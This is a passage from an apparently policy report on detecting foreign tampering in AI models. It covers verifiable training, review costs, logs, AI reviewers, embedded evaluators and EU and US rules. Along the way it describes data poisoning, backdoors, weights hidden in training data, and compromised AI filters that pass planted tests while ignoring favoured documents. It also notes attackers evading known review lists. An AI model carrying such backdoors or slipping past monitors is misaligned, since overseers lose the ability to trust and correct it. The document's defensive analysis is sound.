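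That makes results repeatable on one type of machine but not necessarily on another. *OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further by presenting a pretraining run that anyone can audit step by step on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. This also helps against a tampered compiler, which could have deceived the inspectors in Banbury. An inspector who repeats a step on another company's chips, with different software, should see a mismatch if someone has tampered with either system.

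Open-1B is much smaller than commercial models, but larger developers are working on exact repetition too. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning, cites NVIDIA's 2026 guidance on getting identical results each time in pretraining. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical outputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but only for one common type of layer and only when running a model, not training it.

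Repeating training exactly can take a lot of computing and storage when the hardware differs. One method records how the original machine rounded its results, so that the inspector can round the same way. Su and colleagues calculated that this method would add almost five times as much computing as OVIG, a later method, and need more than 1,000 times as much storage.

### Proving the training with cryptography

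An inspector can repeat a segment of training only if the developer discloses its weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It is a cryptographic certificate that a stated computation was carried out correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. The developer turns each training step into a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random challenges then test whether those values satisfy the equations, and a false value has only a negligible chance of passing.

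If the developer proved every training step, no segment would go unchecked and the verifier would have very little to do, but the developer would have to do much more computation. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved fine-tuning steps that changed only a small LoRA add-on to models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step. They explain that proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, whereas AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, and that the developer must account for every intermediate value.

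*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds, and that a laptop can check the final proof in about a fifth of a second. At that speed, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps would take two to four days, which a developer might accept for a sensitive government model. If proving pretraining also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a 90-day run would take nearly 250 years to prove on the same machines. It would probably take even longer, because pretraining changes all the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that training only a small add-on cut the work by a factor of ten.

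Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for large language models, so they prove test results instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how that model scored. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. The amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the model was trained.

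The proof stops a provider from answering the auditor with a different model or altering individual answers, the kind of cheating Godinot and colleagues describe. But it offers no evidence about how the developer trained the model, and a hidden trigger is as hard to find as in any other test. Liang and colleagues run the proof on a copy of the model with rounded weights. Since quantization attacks can make a model behave differently after rounding, an auditor would need to know that the copy behaves like the model people use.

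### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, so someone elsewhere can confirm that the declared training program started. The developer must use this protection from the beginning of the run, because nobody can add it afterward.

Processors in these environments must encrypt everything they send to each other, which slows training down. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. Sending the data in larger pieces cut this to about three times.

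Newer hardware and different software seem to have greatly reduced the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent when training models with 41 to 43 billion weights on eight GPUs. For one of those models, the slowdown rose to 24 percent with a more compact number format. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably has an interest in low figures, though they describe their set-up in detail.

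All eight GPUs were in one machine, while developers train the largest models on many machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, but they note that the protection blocks the fast direct route between a GPU's memory and the network. They also did not test whether the protection is secure.

| Method | Measured cost | Largest model in the test | What a regulator has to trust |
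|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random segments (Su and colleagues) | 14% more computing, with five inspectors repeating 5% of the run | 4 billion weights, of which 25 million changed | Most of the inspectors, and the tolerance |
| Proof of each fine-tuning step (Liao and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion weights, of which only a small add-on changed | Cryptographic assumptions, and that the equations describe the declared training |
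| Proof of test results (Liang and colleagues) | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main calculations only | 13 billion weights | The same, and that the tests are good enough |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% slower | About 43 billion weights, on one machine | Intel, NVIDIA and the security of their chips |

Repeating segments is inexpensive only because 95 percent of the run goes unchecked. Su and colleagues make up for this by requiring a deposit, about $490 in their example, that the developer loses if the run fails the check. A larger deposit could deter a cloud company that wants to save money by skipping work, but a state that wants a backdoor in a model used by another country's government might not care about losing it.

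Trusted hardware covers the whole run, but a regulator worried about foreign influence has to consider who made the chips. American officials may be comfortable relying on Intel and NVIDIA, but officials in Beijing presumably would not be. Other governments would have to decide whether their concern about foreign suppliers extends to American ones.

### Which attacks a verified run rules out

A complete check of a run would rule out many of the attacks described earlier. An intruder could not swap in a poisoned model, because the released weights would no longer match the last checkpoint. A cloud host could not add extra examples to the data or alter the loss function while leaving the declared code clean. A company could not download a Qwen model, rename it and claim to have trained it from scratch, because it would have to produce a training history that starts from random weights and leads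 to the finished model. A spot check gives the same protection only when the tampering affects enough segments.

An attack that is part of the declared recipe will still pass, whether it uses poisoned web pages, number strings from a biased teacher model or a hidden path in the architecture. A developer who trains 20 models honestly and releases the most biased one will also pass, unless the rules require every run to be registered. The check does not cover anything that happens after the last checkpoint, such as compression or a change to the system prompt.

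The declared code could even contain the attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a developer who hides finished weights inside the training data, along with code that copies them into the model. An inspector who repeated this "training" would get a perfect match. The paper suggests that inspectors write the main framework of the training program themselves and isolate the developer's functions within it, so that data can affect the weights only through something resembling normal training. They could then concentrate on reading the code that computes the model's outputs.

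Data is harder to restrict in this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that outside suppliers could be compromised and that someone could generate synthetic data with malicious intent, so inspectors may still need to audit the data or the code that produced it. Banerjee and Aarne likewise recommend tamper-proof logs and data audits as separate defences. The two are more useful together, because an auditor cannot be sure that a model was trained on a developer's data unless the training run has been verified. If it has, a poisoned document in the data is evidence about the model itself, and an investigator can trace when it was used in training and who supplied it.

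## Can regulators afford to oversee design choices one by one?

Regulators can probably afford expert review of the design choices that matter most at each developer. Reviewing every choice at a frontier developer could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and delay a model by months, and it would still miss harm caused by a combination of innocent-looking choices. Secure logs and a second person's approval cover far more choices for less money, but they offer little protection when the company's owner is behind the tampering.

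### A rough cost model

Suppose that a developer makes N consequential choices, that experts review a share f of them, and that each review takes h hours. With r reviewers working eight hours a day, the job takes Nfh/8r working days. Much of it can happen while training continues, so only a share s of those days holds up the release. If a reviewer's hour costs w and a working day of delay costs the developer L, the total is

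C = Nfh × (w + sL/8r)

Nobody seems to have measured these inputs for a real developer. The values below are guesses, chosen to show the scale of the problem.

| Input | Small developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential choices (N) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Hours per review (h) | 8 | 20 |
| Cost of a reviewer's hour (w) | $150 | $150 |
| Reviewers (r) | 2 | 50 |
| Share of review time that delays release (s) | 10% | 10% |
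| Cost of one working day's delay (L) | $5,000 | $5 million |
| **Cost of reviewing every choice** | **$725,000** | **$560 million** |
| **Cost of reviewing one choice in ten** | **$72,500** | **$56 million** |

A full review would cost the small developer more than the $450,000 that Ganesh and colleagues cite for training a model of GPT-3's quality. It would add about half to the cost of a frontier developer's $1 billion training run, roughly the price that the research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 for the largest runs of 2027. Reviewing a tenth of the choices would add about 16 percent to the small developer's training cost and 6 percent to the frontier developer's.

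Doubling the number of choices, the share reviewed or the hours per review doubles the bill for either company. Doubling the reviewers' wage would raise the small developer's bill by 83 percent but the frontier developer's by only 11 percent, because delay accounts for $500 million of the frontier developer's $560 million. Hiring 200 reviewers instead of 50 would cut the cost of delay to $125 million.

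A regulator would normally pay only the wages, about $60 million for the frontier developer. Many governments could afford that, but finding enough people would be harder. The work would take 200 person-years, which would have occupied the whole staff of Huawei's inspection centre in Banbury for five years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

The number of choices is the least certain input, because it depends on what counts as a choice. If each of 10 billion training documents counts as one and takes a minute to read, the wages alone come to $25 billion. Reviewers would also have to check combinations, because in the experiments with inductive backdoors each training example was harmless and the effect came from all of them together. Checking 20,000 choices in pairs would take about 200 million reviews, and some effects need more than two choices.

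Official estimates of compliance costs are much lower. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. A study for the Commission estimated a further €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to set up a quality-management system from scratch. The $72,500 for reviewing a tenth of a small developer's choices falls within the range of these figures, but the European estimates cover documents, procedures and tests for products such as hiring software and leave out the cost of searching for a saboteur. They also predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

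### Choosing what to review

Reviewing a random tenth of the choices gives poor protection against a single act of tampering. If a reviewer who examines the tampered choice has a 50 percent chance of noticing the problem, the overall chance of catching it is 5 percent.

A regulator can catch more attacks by concentrating on the riskiest choices. Suppose that 1,600 of the frontier developer's 20,000 choices account for 60 percent of likely attacks. With a budget for 2,000 reviews, the regulator could check all 1,600 and pick another 400 at random. The chance of catching an attack would rise to about 30 percent. But an attacker who knows which 1,600 choices are on the high-risk list will target a different one, where the chance of being caught is only about 1 percent. It helps to keep the list secret and change it between visits. The remaining choices need a cheaper form of protection.

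Reviewers' time is probably best spent on choices that a few people control and that later tests are unlikely to expose. The evidence in earlier sections suggests that these include which model generated the synthetic data, who supplied the post-training examples, what the filters remove, and why the company released one checkpoint or run rather than another. Reviewers can skip anything a machine can check, such as whether the data order matches the declared seed.

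### Logs, approvals and vetting

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a sign. The usual method is to put a hash of each entry into the next one, so changing an entry breaks every link after it. Someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash, or the company could rewrite the whole chain.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log every change and filter they apply to training data, the address and date of each web page, and the model that generated each synthetic example. From that last record, a developer could tell that it was about to train on text from a model closely related to its own, where subliminal learning is strongest. They also suggest storage in which data can't be changed once written, with copies in several places.

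Logging every detail of training would be expensive. A complete history might include the weights and the optimiser's running averages at each step, and Banerjee and Aarne expect this to overwhelm storage. For a model with a trillion weights, a common training set-up needs about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes per step. Saving 100,000 steps would take 1.4 million terabytes and cost about $14 million a month, at one cent per gigabyte a month. Saving only every thousandth step would cost about $14,000 a month.

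Even a perfect log only preserves what people write in it, so an employee can record a poisoned dataset as ordinary customer feedback. The false entry still helps an investigator find out later who made it and what else that person worked on.

Two-person approval is meant to prevent the change. Banerjee and Aarne would require it for dataset changes, filter updates and model releases, and would have someone independent confirm that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. Having a second person spend 15 minutes on each of the frontier developer's 20,000 choices would cost about $750,000, a small fraction of the price of expert review.

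Requiring two approvers offers less protection when a foreign service can choose whom to recruit. If recruitment were random and each employee had a 1 percent chance of working for the service, the chance that both approvers did would be one in 10,000. But a service that knows the rule can try to recruit two people who approve each other's work, or one executive with the power to override the system. More often, an honest colleague will click "approve" on something too complicated to understand in 15 minutes.

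Vetting tries to keep recruited employees out of these positions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend stronger programmes against insider threats. They also suggest splitting up knowledge of the data filters so that no single team understands all of them, which would make it harder for an insider to write poisoned data that passes every stage. They admit that splitting up this knowledge makes the teams less productive, may lead to worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still know the whole system. More generally, they think lost productivity is a main reason companies don't adopt security measures.

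Vetting also reaches only some of the people involved. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* points out that developers collect human feedback through outside firms, which employ workers abroad and college students. The institute, a conservative think tank, says these workers' biases become permanent features of the models, but offers no measurement of this. A small developer can't realistically screen thousands of contractors, but it could limit how much each one contributes, which would limit the damage anyone recruited to tamper with the model could do.

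The institute's own proposal is for Congress to make large developers publish the values they train into their models, their test results and their security incidents, without dictating what those values should be. This would cost regulators almost nothing and help users see political choices that developers make openly, but a company that hides a bias will also leave it out of what it publishes. The proposal to protect whistleblowers and pay them a share of any penalty looks more useful against tampering, because an employee who has seen the instructions for it can supply evidence of intent that a reviewer might never find in the data.

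### AI reviewers

At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, an AI reviewer could read a corpus of 10 trillion tokens for only $1 million. Dealing with what it flags is the harder part.

The AI monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment caught roughly 40 percent of the poisoned conversations and flagged about 2 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, screening 10 billion pretraining documents would produce about 200 million false alarms, which would cost about $500 million for people to read. The developer could discard the flagged documents unread, but then it would never learn whether anyone had attacked it. A 40 percent catch rate would also leave 150 of 250 poisoned documents in place, which is more than the 100 that were too few for an attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

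AI reviewers that examine a model's behaviour have similar weaknesses. In Treutlein and colleagues' test of Anthropic's audit, a person had to recover evidence that the automated agent had left out of its summary. For now, AI review works best for choosing what human reviewers read.

In a blog post, Banerjee suggests using computing power for a different check, in which a developer with a trustworthy copy of the training data feeds all of it back through the finished model and watches for misbehaviour. If the data contained the trigger for a backdoor, the reviewer would discover both together. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so the check would cost at least $300 million for a run that used $1 billion of computing. Someone would also have to recognise the misbehaviour, and a slight preference for one politician would be easy to miss.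 Banerjee considers that kind of backdoor not very dangerous, but this seems too relaxed for a model that helps officials read public comments. The check would also fail where the trigger never appears in the data, as with an inductive backdoor.

An AI reviewer might itself be compromised. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 percent of poisoned documents. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of those documents get past both. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the same attacker has compromised both reviewers so that they miss every poisoned document, the expected share rises to about 6 percent, and 5 points of that come from the shared compromise. Adding a third reviewer with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 5 percent.

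A reviewing model and the model under review can share a source in several ways. A company may use its previous model to check data for the next one, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalties to its successors through the synthetic data it generates. Two companies may also have trained on the same poisoned web pages. A reviewer with the same backdoor would encounter the trigger in the documents it was supposed to flag.

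Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This is sensible, but models from different companies can share origins. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are derived from Qwen, and Alibaba has reportedly trained Qwen on the outputs of American models. A regulator would need to know the origins of the reviewing models as well as those of the models under review.

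As another safeguard, the regulator can plant 300 documents known to be malicious and see whether the filter catches them. If it catches them all, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of documents like those. A filter model with a narrow loyalty to one party would pass this test easily, because it would catch every planted document and ignore only those that served that party.

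### What outside evaluators get now

Any reviewer needs access, and until recently most outside evaluators had little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but *Anthropic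 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require the removal of some sensitive information.

METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the review, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. That right lets readers tell a complete report from one whose evidence has been removed.

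OpenAI followed in November with four groups of what it calls embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the groups, whose terms vary.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models try to subvert their developer's control | OpenAI may request redactions, and must confirm information from staff interviews unless Apollo can establish it independently |
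| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
| Transluce | Six weeks, on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

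Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

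OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work across training, testing and internal use. By early December, though, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models act against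 users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

Six people working for four months supply about 4,000 hours. Under the assumptions above, that would cover only 200 of a frontier developer's 20,000 choices, or 1 percent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

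None of these evaluators has announced a search for foreign tampering. They mainly look for models that misbehave because of how training went, though a model that a foreign service had sabotaged might show some of the same signs. To investigate the cause, they would also need supplier contracts, records of who changed which dataset, and perhaps personnel files. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can share sensitive material without losing control of it by having auditors work in secure rooms or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Personnel files would be harder to share because of privacy as well as security.

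### Four levels of assurance

Two reports that both say "independently audited" can therefore describe very different amounts of checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. As the levels rise, auditors get more time and deeper access, and rely less on the company's word.

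The scale covers safety and security in general. Applied to foreign tampering, it might look like this:

| Level | What auditors might do about tampering |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test the finished model for a few weeks and read the developer's description of its data and suppliers |
| 2 | Sample the training data, read change logs and interview staff over several months |
| 3 | Stay on site, choose their own samples without warning and check the logs against other records |
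| 4 | Verify the whole training run, as well as the data and the people who supplied it, without relying on the company's own systems |

On this reading, Transluce's six weeks belong near the lowest level, while METR's arrangement with Anthropic may be closer to the second. The fourth level would need methods that do not yet work at frontier scale, because recomputing a whole training run roughly doubles its cost and cryptographic proofs of pretraining would take centuries.

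The levels are most useful for deciding how much checking each use of a model needs. A ministry that uses a model to summarise restaurant licences might accept level 1. Level 2 might not be enough for military planning, because auditors would still depend on records that a hostile owner could have falsified.

### What current rules require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain their design choices. Developers of general-purpose models must document their key choices and the reasons for them, where their data came from, how they filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. But the Act exempts many openly released models from the technical documentation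 unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A small open-weight model from a foreign developer could therefore reach European companies with very little documentation of how its developer made it.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, explicitly cover data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. Providers must have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to both. A company that builds hiring software on Qwen would have to consider whether the model had been poisoned, though the Act sets no standard for how much checking is enough.

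The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds detail for the most powerful models. It includes background checks on people who can access unreleased weights, checks of training data for signs of tampering, and, in many cases, outside evaluation. These are controls on process, and the regulator still learns about them mostly from documents the developer wrote.

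American rules rely more on testing the finished product. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That is long enough to question a model thoroughly but far too short to reconstruct how it was made. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic mentions, some developers have separately pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

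A 2025 order on federal purchasing requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and the order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights when they can. An agency that follows the order will therefore usually see a model's outputs and the vendor's description of them.

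The United States has moved towards excluding Chinese companies. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and several states have banned DeepSeek from government devices. These measures did not stop the Federal Register's website from using Qwen, another Chinese model.

| Rule | Main method |
|---|---|
| EU documentation of data and design choices | Process, mostly on paper |
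| EU adversarial testing of the most powerful models | Outputs |
| EU code of practice on vetting and data checks | Process |
| US framework for access before release | Outputs |
| US order on neutral models in government | Outputs and vendor disclosures |
| US bans on DeepSeek | Exclusion of the supplier |

### Excluding suppliers instead

Excluding a model takes few resources and doesn't require proof of tampering. The strongest justification for it is ownership. Logs and two-person approval protect a company against a disloyal employee, but they fail when everyone who approves a change answers to the same owner and that owner answers to a foreign state. The US government reasoned similarly about TikTok and Kaspersky. An agency with only a few weeks and no access to the training records may have no better option.

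A ban on Chinese companies' models relies on labels, and a model labeled American can be built from Chinese weights, as some Nemotron models are. To catch such models, regulators would have to trace the origins of every model they buy, which requires much of the inspection that the ban was supposed to replace. The ban also does nothing to stop a foreign state from recruiting an employee at an American company or planting text on the open web.

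Excluding models because of who owns them can remove the ones that are easiest to examine. An open-weight Chinese model carries more ownership risk than a closed American one, but testers have a better chance of finding any problem in it. Neither is clearly safer for every use. Testing an offline copy may be enough for a task that uses public data and gives the model no power to act, such as searching comments. The case for exclusion is much stronger for an agent with access to classified networks.

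Governments also have their own motives for choosing exclusion. A ban can protect domestic companies from cheaper competitors, and officials can announce one without publishing test results. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell whether the government found a danger, suspected one or wanted to help its own industry.

### Bias in the government's own favour

According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the US executive branch has every reason to look for a model that favours China or the company that made it, but no such reason to look for one that favours the president. Yet every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the government, according to the essay, belongs to the executive branch.

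The same branch has great influence over the developers. It awards their contracts, including four Pentagon agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, grants or withholds export licences for chips, and enforces competition law. Officials might never need to ask for a favourable model, because a company that wants quick approval can guess what its evaluator would like and train accordingly. Investigators would then have no order to find. An evaluator with deep access to a model could also use that access to shape it.

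The essay gives evidence about incentives but identifies no model that an American administration has biased this way. Its closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts found that this pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide the constitutional question. Still, excluding foreign suppliers could make the problem worse, because the remaining companies would be those that depend most on the government that excluded the others.

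FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions. Members of Congress have political interests too, but these differ from the president's and from each other's, so someone would be looking for a bias that favored one side. The evaluator would need access to weights and training data to have much chance of detecting a well-hidden loyalty.

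Congress may take years to act. In the meantime, FAI recommends that independent researchers test the commercial models congressional offices already use, since these are largely the same products the public can buy. Researchers could not test a version a company had built for a classified network.
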